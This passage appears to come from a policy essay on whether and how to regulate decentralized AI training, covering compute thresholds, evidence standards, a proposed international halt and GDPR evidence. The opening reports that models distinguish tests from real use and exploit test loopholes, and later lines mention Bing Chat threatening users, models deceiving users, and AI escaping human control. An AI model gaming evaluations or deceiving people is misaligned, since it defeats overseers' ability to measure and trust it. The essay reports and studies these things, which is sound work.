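Better testing only partly resolves the dilemma. The 2026 edition notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Test results are also poor predictors of how a model will perform in practice. Tests may therefore not yet be able to provide the clear evidence that a government is waiting for.

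*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. One reason it gives is that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a record without accidents can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

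Casper and colleagues then turn to industries that used uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made similar appeals around 1990. Casper and colleagues see the same pattern in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 while calling for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The comparison shows that demanding proof can serve an industry's interests. But tobacco and climate change are both cases where the early warnings proved correct, so they can't show how often such warnings are right. A fair test would also count the warnings that proved wrong.

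The position they criticise is more moderate than the tobacco comparison suggests. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) write in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They note that no solid evidence supports the compute thresholds in EU and US policy. But they want governments to address the shortage of evidence by funding research on marginal risk, studying transparency requirements, and setting up early warning systems that combine laboratory tests with reports of actual misuse.

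Bommasani and colleagues also propose a blueprint that pairs possible developments, such as a particular dangerous ability, with suitable responses. People who disagree about whether something will happen could still agree on what to do if it does. This is the best answer to the fear that proof of danger will come too late, since governments would not have to start the debate after the warning. It works only if the response is still effective by then. Governments can tighten a reporting duty after a warning, but a plan to withdraw published weights would be useless.

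Casper and colleagues call the milestones in this proposal unworkably vague. They also object that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed for-profit industry affiliations, including positions at companies that regulation might affect. A later version of the proposal acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. The missing disclosures are a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't show whether its argument is wrong.

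The disagreement narrows once the type of rule is specified. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 suggestions include registering frontier models, documenting compute use, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

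By this distinction, a ban on permissionless training is substantive and highly committal, and would need strong evidence of danger. Requiring developers to register large runs commits a government to much less. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for this purpose because, they argue, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork for companies the rule was not meant to cover. Bommasani and colleagues themselves suggest that a registry of capable models might improve transparency. The two groups therefore disagree less about monitoring decentralized training than about how much evidence should be required before restricting it.

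Process rules fit decentralized projects less well than they fit large companies. Casper and colleagues answer complaints about cost partly by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most burdensome measures. That does not help a startup like Pluralis, which has $7.6 million of funding according to Kryś and colleagues. Most of the 15 measures also require a developer who can write the documents, so they could produce evidence about decentralized training only while its projects still have organisers.

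### Rules that assume a few large builders

In April 2025 Clark argued that decentralized training "will alter the political economy of superintelligence", meaning who has the power to build the most advanced AI. If networks produced good models that earned money, loose federations of organisations could pool hardware from around the world and become a new kind of competitor. Rules written for a few companies would then cover only some developers.

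Clark's argument was conditional on models such as INTELLECT-2 being good and generating economic value, and early results were discouraging. Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralized training or a wider problem with the post-training method caused this. They expect large companies to keep leading because these companies can quickly adopt any technique that works for volunteers and can afford more and better chips. Clark's argument therefore supports monitoring the field more than it supports forecasting that federations will soon rival frontier developers.

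Having more AI builders would also bring benefits. Kryś and colleagues suggest that collectively owned models could protect people and countries from dependence on a few AI companies, and that training without centralizing private data could make use of data that owners now refuse to share. Governments that value those benefits have reason to monitor the new builders without driving them out.

Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers who want to avoid regulation may be able to escape registration and monitoring by training on dispersed hardware, and that rules must therefore be designed to detect and prevent such training.

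The strongest counterargument is that dispersing a run does not reduce the compute it needs. Kryś and colleagues expect large supplies of chips to remain an advantage for this reason. A dispersed run can also already be covered by the European and Californian thresholds, but it would be hard to find. Kryś and colleagues think work on checking the identity of cloud customers and recognising large training jobs is moving too slowly. Even a government that sees no need for new duties therefore has a reason to invest in detection now.

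### The strictest proposal

Scher and colleagues want a far more drastic response. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities.

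Governments would enforce these limits by locating existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until reliable monitoring devices built into the chips could take over some of the work. The agreement would also prohibit some AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits less effective. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without these restrictions even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. If a country refused to comply, the coalition could start with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to disrupting its projects.

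These limits are low compared with those in similar proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, four of which, including MIRI's, name compute thresholds. The other three would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk, and below the compute used to train models that anyone could already download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5×10^24.

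The agreement would almost freeze decentralized training at its present size. All four runs described earlier used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so each would have needed approval. A project could use only about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B before reaching the ban. A B200 chip performs more than twice as many operations per second as an H100, so every eight-chip server that joined the Covenant-72B run would also have had to be in a monitored facility. Open participation over the internet could hardly continue under these rules.

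The case for the agreement holds only if superintelligence is possible fairly soon, researchers are unlikely to learn in time how to align it (make it reliably pursue human interests), and the likely result is bad enough to justify giving up useful technology for what may be decades. Scher and colleagues also assume that society could not adequately defend itself against such systems, that progress will continue to depend on large amounts of compute, and that the major powers could enforce a halt worldwide.

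They do not fully defend the claim about alignment, but point to current failures, such as models that deceive users despite their developers' efforts. To show the scale of the danger, they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. Most respondents, however, put the chance lower, and the question assumed that such AI had already arrived. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas.

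Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive measures. This reasoning also holds at lower estimates of risk, but it then has to be weighed against the downsides. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

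Even if every premise is true, the argument supports limits on everyone who trains AI, not only on decentralized projects. If the danger is superintelligence, companies that train with a thousand times as much compute are far more likely to build it first. The limits would need to include decentralized training so that developers could not use it to avoid them.

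## What is the case for waiting?

There is a good case against restricting decentralized training now. A small group of companies owns the hardware for frontier training, decentralized models are weaker than models that anyone can download, and rules that American officials and lawmakers drafted in 2023 and 2024 quickly became outdated. These facts don't make a good case for doing nothing, though, because they could change within a few years, and defences against misused AI take time to build, whoever trains the model.

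### Few owners of frontier hardware

In March 2025, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called fears about dispersed training overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they reason that only around a dozen companies own data centers that can supply a frontier run, even one that spans several sites. A government could track these companies' chip purchases without knowing which building each chip ended up in. Cloud providers record each customer's usage, so they would notice anyone renting enough computing power for a frontier run. If they shared those records, they could also spot a customer who split a run between several providers. Secret construction is unlikely, since even the smaller sites would be large and laying fiber between them would take major building work.

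The US Department of Commerce arrived at a similar number. When it proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. It described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. A small office could keep track of even 15.

Heim and Pilz were responding to a concern about companies that train across their own data centers, and their reasoning applies less well to volunteer networks. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed only one eight-chip server, and a provider that rents out one such server has no reason to be suspicious. The 290 or so peers needed for a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP could rent from dozens of providers in different countries. To detect them, providers would have to share records on small customers too. Kryś and colleagues add that a network can disguise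 its traffic. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronized about every 38 minutes, and a developer could delay some exchanges to hide the regular pattern.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that scores a model's attempts at problems, could weaken the argument for companies as well, because the chips exchange updates less often than in pretraining. Transformer suggests that if companies come to rely on it, they may no longer need the huge sites and fiber links that make them easy to monitor. In the same article, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI warned that researchers did not yet understand the new method well. Later evidence is thin, and at the end of 2025 INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI had found. If companies did spread out their training, their purchase records would remain, so a government would lose some physical signs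 of a large run but keep the list of possible owners.

### No business reason to use the internet

Frontier companies can afford data centers, which train more efficiently, so Epoch AI expects them to leave internet training to smaller firms. Erdil attributes the difference in efficiency to delays over long distances. Data loses a little time at each connection, longer routes have more connections, and signals in fiber travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light. Google DeepMind and Meta publish research on low-communication training, but Epoch AI notes that these techniques also help companies reuse older hardware and keep a run going when machines fail. Frontier companies might turn to internet training if regulation made their data centers expensive enough.

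Epoch AI also doubts that decentralized projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. That is reassuring if the danger lies at the frontier, but less so for dangers that appear earlier, because Epoch AI expects better algorithms and hardware to keep decentralized models from trailing very far behind. It notes that these projects limit what regulators can reach if enforcement depends on finding large data centers. A developer who wanted to avoid the rules could use decentralized training for any run that a volunteer network the size of Folding@home could handle.

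### Rules that fit the technology of their day

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, shows how quickly a technical definition can age. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report on their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined such a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", joined by data-center networking of over 100 gigabits a second, with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

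The cluster definition described a typical frontier site of 2023. A company with ten linked sites, each just under the limit, would have had no cluster to report. A volunteer network would have failed the location test, and also the networking test, since Covenant-72B's peers uploaded at 110 megabits a second, about 900 times too slow. The duty to report on models had no location test, so a company that organised a decentralized run above 10^26 operations would still have had to report it.

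Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the order treated a model trained by a foreign customer of an American cloud provider as potentially dangerous only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in one place. If the customer had split the same run between distant sites, the model would have fallen outside the definition.

In September 2024 the department proposed a fix that no longer required the machines to be in one place but raised the minimum networking speed to 300 gigabits a second. The new wording could have covered a company's separate sites if fast enough links joined them, but volunteer networks would have been even further from qualifying. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) later confirmed to Congress, less than 15 months after it was signed.

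Biden's executive order is weaker evidence for waiting than it first seems. The network that trained Covenant-72B averaged about 7×10^16 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times below the cluster limit, so the order would not have covered it even with a perfect definition. Biden had also told the Commerce Department to update the definitions regularly, and the department proposed new ones within eleven months. This supports letting an agency revise technical details, which concerns how to write a rule as much as when to write it.

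Dean Ball, a policy writer, criticizes compute thresholds more broadly in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024. He argues that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers startups and other small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare them, it misses models with the abilities they meant to regulate, because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Ball's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Within 18 months, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

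Ball's best example is SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. It was meant for the next generation of frontier models, and its original threshold was 10^26 operations. Later versions added a training cost of $100 million, which would have raised the threshold as compute became cheaper. While the bill was awaiting a decision, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. They tend to do better with more time, so some of their ability comes from the compute used to run them. Ball thought the bill probably wouldn't have covered either model, so it was becoming outdated before it could become law.

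A later estimate supports him. In a footnote, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives what it calls a speculative guess that the full o1 model took 4×10^25 FLOP. That is below SB 1047's threshold but four times the European one. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that followed within months, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, which is below both. The European threshold would have covered o1, the first reasoning model, but not R1, unless the Commission designated R1 individually.

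Ball also points to a weakness in rules that require cloud providers to check the identity of large customers. If the requirement starts at a published amount of compute, anyone who wants to avoid it knows how small to make each piece of a training run.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, extends the criticism to nearly every frontier AI law then in force or in draft. He argues that these laws assume new abilities come mainly from larger pretraining runs. If that stops being true, more companies will reach the frontier in more ways, and regulators will no longer be able to focus on a few familiar companies. His evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits came largely from press reports of disappointing runs. In April 2026 Epoch AI still called compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, though it was counting compute for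 experiments and serving users as well as training. Compute remains informative, but pretraining compute alone is less informative to regulators than it was in 2023.

Both writers recommend some action in the meantime. Caputo wants more transparency and closer monitoring of other inputs, such as data and the compute used to run models. Ball wants governments to build institutions and laws for a world in which they do not control AI, and he accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies talking to officials. He also expects progress in decentralized training, a term he uses mainly for training across several data centers, because large companies, startups, universities and Chinese developers would all gain from it. Rules written for today's networks may therefore become outdated as quickly as the cluster definition did, but governments may need rules soon.

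### What decentralized models add to the risk

Decentralized training adds little marginal risk at present, because its models are much weaker than those that anyone can download. The chat version of Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1, released more than a year earlier, solved 97.3% of the harder competition problems in MATH and answered 71.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Because the tests differ, we can't work out the exact gap from these scores.

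Much smaller open models also do well. Epoch AI reports that a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters solved 83.9% of MATH after distillation, which is training on a stronger model's output, in this case R1's. Distilled models can be tuned too closely to particular tests, and this one scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. Still, it has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI also judged INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, about as capable as an open Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion.

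Covenant-72B used about an eighth of R1's compute. If the compute used in decentralized runs grows fivefold a year, one would match R1's around the middle of 2027, when R1 would be about two and a half years old. By then, someone looking for a dangerous model would have stronger open models to choose from. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are already stronger than R1, and Epoch AI found in April that open models had stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier as it advanced.

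Distillation could help decentralized projects close some of the gap. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distill it, far fewer than the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. But other small developers can also distill existing open models, so distillation adds little to the marginal risk of decentralized training.

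The comparison would change if companies stopped publishing strong models, and their policies have been erratic. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI the path forward, but by April 2026 Meta had reportedly considered keeping new models closed, then said it planned to offer open versions eventually. Epoch AI saw Alibaba moving towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If all the leading developers closed their models, the published models that serve as the baseline would stop improving, and decentralized projects could in time overtake them. Low marginal risk is therefore a reason to postpone restrictions only while companies keep publishing better models.

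### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes how governments could use the time that waiting provides. The "adaptation buffer" starts when a dangerous ability appears in frontier models, or when experts can clearly see it coming, and ends when the ability becomes widely available. During that time, governments know roughly what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

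Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of target. A frontier target covers whichever models are most advanced at the time, and governments can pursue it by watching the few companies with enormous clusters. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

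Nuclear controls have been demanding even with a material that inspectors can track. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says they have involved an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It says enforcement was at least somewhat feasible because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

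Because decentralized networks are far behind the frontier, restricting them mostly means trying to keep their models below a fixed level of capability. Suppose a government allowed training runs up to 10^24 FLOP, the strict limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, and wanted the permitted models to become no more capable over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the government would have to lower the limit to about 4×10^21 FLOP after five years. One eight-chip server like those that trained Covenant-72B could do that much computation in about 12 days.

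Toner would use the time to make attacks harder and less damaging. For cyberattacks, she suggests a large programme to improve the security of power grids and other critical infrastructure, incentives to build the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and plans for recovery after a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, expanding disease monitoring, stockpiling protective equipment, and building capacity for rapid vaccine production. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these as sketches. An advantage of these measures for decentralized training is that they work regardless of who trained the model. A company that refuses to make a dangerous DNA sequence provides the same protection whether the customer used a model from Meta or from a volunteer network.

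Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They call for measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it has spread, because limits on who develops AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and these limits also block useful applications. Heim, a co-author, is calm about today's short list of companies, but he also has a plan for when the list grows.

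Open-weight releases currently determine the length of the buffer, the time between an ability appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of how far these releases trail closed models implies that the buffer is likely to last no more than about a year. On the earlier projections, decentralized projects would take between two and three and a half years to match the same ability, so restricting them today would not lengthen the buffer. If companies stopped publishing weights, decentralized training might become what ends the buffer, and restricting it would then help preserve the buffer.

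Toner writes that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities by months or years, which she supports, and that researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She cites trials in which companies measure how much their models help people with tasks related to biological weapons. OpenAI had already written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had begun.

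Waiting without preparing wastes the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology as well, then during 2026 they would have approached the level that led several developers to add safeguards in 2025. A government that spent those months waiting for proof would have little time left for measures that don't take effect immediately, such as training hospital staff or building vaccine capacity.

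Preparation can also be tied too closely to a disputed rule. Executive Order 14110 defined a cluster and also told agencies to develop a framework for screening DNA orders and to make research funding conditional on using suppliers that follow it. Toner cites that screening as an example of what governments should expand. When Trump revoked the order, both the definition and the screening lost its backing, although Caputo noted that month that many of the rules it had called for would remain until agencies rescinded them.

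Toner warns that adaptation could still fail. The buffer may be too short, several threats may arrive together, or a new technique may suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, because societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none living with machines more capable than people. If the danger is an AI system escaping human control, the case for waiting to regulate decentralized training has to rest on the concentration of hardware, because frontier companies would probably meet that danger first.

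## Would early rules protect the largest AI companies?

Early rules that placed the same duties on every developer would protect the largest AI companies, because a cost that is minor for a large company can use up much of a small project's budget. Rules that apply only to developers above a certain size largely avoid this. California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, but this may also exempt a volunteer network that earns nothing.

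### Fixed costs and missing owners

Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, so it does not grow with the size of the developer. A lawyer needs about as long to work out whether a law applies to a small model as to a large one. If the paperwork for one model cost a hypothetical $500,000, a company that spends $500 million on a training run would pay 0.1% more. Covenant-72B used about 135 chips for about 80 days, or roughly 260,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, that run cost about $1 million, and the same paperwork would have raised its cost by half.

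Real rules would burden small and large developers less unevenly than a fixed cost would, because some costs grow with the developer, such as testing a more capable model or guarding a larger data center. Burdening a small project also helps large companies only if the project would otherwise have competed with them. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a model that Meta released in 2023, so making it more expensive would hardly have protected Meta in 2026. The rules would harm competition later, if they kept a potential rival from ever starting.

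A network without an operator cannot meet reporting requirements, however much money it has, because nobody is entitled to sign its reports. Illinois, for example, will require annual disclosure statements that cover corporate identity, ownership and points of contact, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). If a law required a license before training, a company could pay to comply, but a network with no legal person could not apply and would in effect be banned.

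The companies behind today's projects could comply with a reporting requirement. But whoever files the report becomes the responsible party, and developers who aim for full decentralization don't want their project to have one.

### Evidence from data protection law

AI laws are too recent to show much about their effect on competition, so the nearest evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies may use the personal data of EU residents since 25 May 2018. It applies to companies of any size, wherever they are based, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

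*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps left the store. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

Users probably lost little from the apps that left, which together had only about 3.3% of the market. They lost more from the apps that were never released. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which projects would succeed. If small AI projects are equally hard to judge, a rule that discourages weak ones would also discourage some good ones.

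Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the study overestimates how many apps the GDPR drove out. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then removed outdated ones on a large scale for the first time. The number of apps in Google's store began to fall weeks before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop.

The result for new apps is better supported. Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. But their working paper had not gone through peer review, and they could not find a group of apps unaffected by the law. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 37.7% and 50% of apps from developers in six distant countries. They interpreted these similar rates as a sign that the law had effects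 worldwide, but a cause unrelated to the law could also explain them.

The app study provides little evidence on whether large companies gained, but Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined this directly in *Privacy & market concentration*. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 leading websites, posing as a user in France, and recorded which outside companies supplied each site with technology for tasks such as showing advertisements or counting visitors. One week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because the shares of Google and Facebook grew.

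In this case the large companies gained because of their customers' choices. A website that worries about its legal risk may prefer a well-known supplier, whatever that supplier pays to comply. A small AI project could lose business customers in the same way if they doubted that its model was lawful.

Overall vendor use and concentration returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues lacked a clean control group, and part of the recovery may reflect growth in vendor use that had been under way for years. Weak enforcement may also have contributed, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020 and websites had time to learn how much of the law they could ignore. A strictly enforced rule might concentrate a market for longer. The 15% and 17% figures also appear in *Privacy and Market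 Concentration*, the version later published in a peer-reviewed journal.

These studies are evidence against requiring every AI developer to get a license, because such a rule would resemble the GDPR. They are a poor guide to a rule that covers only a handful of companies, unless it gradually expands to cover many more.

### Thresholds that reach further each year

Prices and published forecasts both support policy writer Dean Ball's point that a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover startups. At the assumed rent of $4 an hour, 10^25 FLOP on the chips that trained Covenant-72B would cost about $21 million. If the price of compute halved every two years, the same run would cost about $5 million four years later, and many more startups could afford it.

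Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass the thresholds. They projected the world's total AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided this compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range containing 90% of their simulations in brackets.

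| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers: about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528 models. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, the same years they had used to fit it.

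Both forecasts count models, and one company can release many. Epoch AI has listed 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only 12 developers made these models, and 19 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the list also includes smaller companies, such as the startups Inflection and Mistral, which had each trained a model at or just above the European threshold by early 2024.

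Regulators could avoid this drift by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The rule would permanently exempt small developers, but it would also exempt any decentralized run that stayed a thousand times smaller than the largest, even if the resulting model could do serious harm.

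### Revenue tests

California and Illinois instead combine a fixed computing threshold with a revenue test. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, uses the same two limits as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million a year. The Illinois law will require companies above both limits to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). If an audit cost the $500,000 assumed earlier, any of these companies would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue on it.

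Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish the transparency report California requires, which covers basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Brookings, an American research institute, estimates that the California law covers five to eight companies. That estimate may be unreliable, because Brookings also claims that no model has reached 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with 4.6×10^26.

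Some of the largest companies have backed these laws. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Their support is weak evidence that the rules would hurt smaller rivals, because the main costs fall on companies of their own size. They may prefer one standard to many, or want the safeguards. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the audits because it thought they would force private auditors to make very subjective judgments.

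A revenue test is weak because revenue measures neither the danger of a model nor the resources behind it. A startup could raise billions and train a frontier model before it had sold much. A volunteer network with no revenue would escape the main duties too. Payment in crypto tokens makes the test harder to apply, because the tokens could become very valuable without any company receiving revenue.

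A test based on the cost of training would close some of this gap if the law counted donated computing at its market price. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $200 million at the assumed rental price, twice the $100 million threshold in the later versions of SB 1047. The state would still need to find someone it could compel to comply.

### Would decentralized training spread power?

The case against burdening small projects is stronger if decentralized training does some good that large companies do not. Kryś and colleagues suggest two benefits, less dependence on a few AI companies and access to private data such as conversations, recordings from cars and security footage. This data would stay on its owner's machines, so countries could cooperate on a model without sending their data abroad.

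So far the projects have shared the work of training much more than control over it. Pluralis kept control of its run. Anyone with an eight-chip server could join Covenant-72B, but buying one would cost at least $250,000, based on the price MIRI gives for the older H100 chip. Participants can rent a server instead, but a project whose participants rent from large cloud companies still depends on those companies.

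Paying participants for useful work also pushes towards concentration, because those with the most chips can earn the most. If payments come with votes or ownership, a few big contributors could end up in control. A network can adopt rules to prevent this, so whether it shares power as promised depends on who can change those rules, who admits participants and who owns the finished model.

The benefit from private data has also not been realized yet. Low-communication training suits private data because the workers don't have to exchange it. But an open network has to check that strangers have done honest work, which is harder if nobody else may see the data they used. A group of hospitals or companies that know each other could avoid this problem, and its members would be legal entities that could comply with a rule.

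The people who make the strongest claims often stand to gain from them. Kryś and colleagues find that most of the $145 million of venture capital went to Nous Research ($50 million), Gensyn ($43 million), and Prime Intellect and Flower Labs ($20 million each). These companies' investors would profit if governments and customers came to see decentralized training as the alternative to big technology companies. The July article in Fair Observer bases its economic case on paying contributors through crypto networks, so people who hold those networks' tokens also have an interest in the argument.

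The article is right that open models are expensive to build and almost free to copy, which gives companies a reason to stop publishing them. Paying contributors could be one way to fund open models without a rich sponsor. The article also praises decentralized networks because, unlike data centers, they can't be sanctioned or seized, but a regulator would consider that a danger. The benefits are plausible enough to justify sparing small projects unnecessary costs, but nobody has yet shown them at a scale that would justify a permanent exemption.

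### The effects of doing nothing

Leaving decentralized training unregulated would still favor large companies, which would keep their advantage in chips and money and bear no extra duties.

Uncertainty about the law can also hurt small developers. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, 36% complained that they did not know the details of the GDPR. One developer said they had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. A project that does not know whether a future law will ban its network has a similar reason to give up, and its investors have a reason to put their money elsewhere. A clear statement that training runs below a certain size face no requirements, or only a short registration, could help small projects more than silence would.

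Rules can also apply only to the largest companies, as the Illinois audits do. Such rules add no cost to projects the size of Covenant-72B, and any effect they have on competition slightly favors smaller developers. Early AI rules therefore don't have to protect the leading companies. But rules that exempt small projects also leave today's decentralized training runs uncovered. A government that wants information about those runs has to place some duty on small developers, and the fixed cost of complying determines how much that duty favors their larger rivals.

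## Would early rules push decentralized training abroad or out of view?

Early rules would probably push some decentralized training into another country, owner or technical form, and a ban would displace far more than a duty to report. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the world's mining recovered within about six months, and much of China's own mining soon reappeared. When American courts closed the music-sharing service Napster, its users moved to networks that were harder to sue. AI training is harder to move than Bitcoin mining or music sharing because it needs scarce chips, and governments already control their export.

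### What a regulator loses

The company behind a decentralized training run can register in another country without moving any computers, because volunteers can keep contributing from where they are. The regulator would then lose access to the company's documents and to the person who has to answer its questions. It would keep some influence if the company still wanted local customers. EU law, for example, covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

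Owners can also move their hardware abroad, or buy or rent their next machines there. The regulator would then be unable to inspect the machines, disconnect them, or detect training from physical signs such as electricity use. It could still get a full account of the run from a company that stayed in the country.

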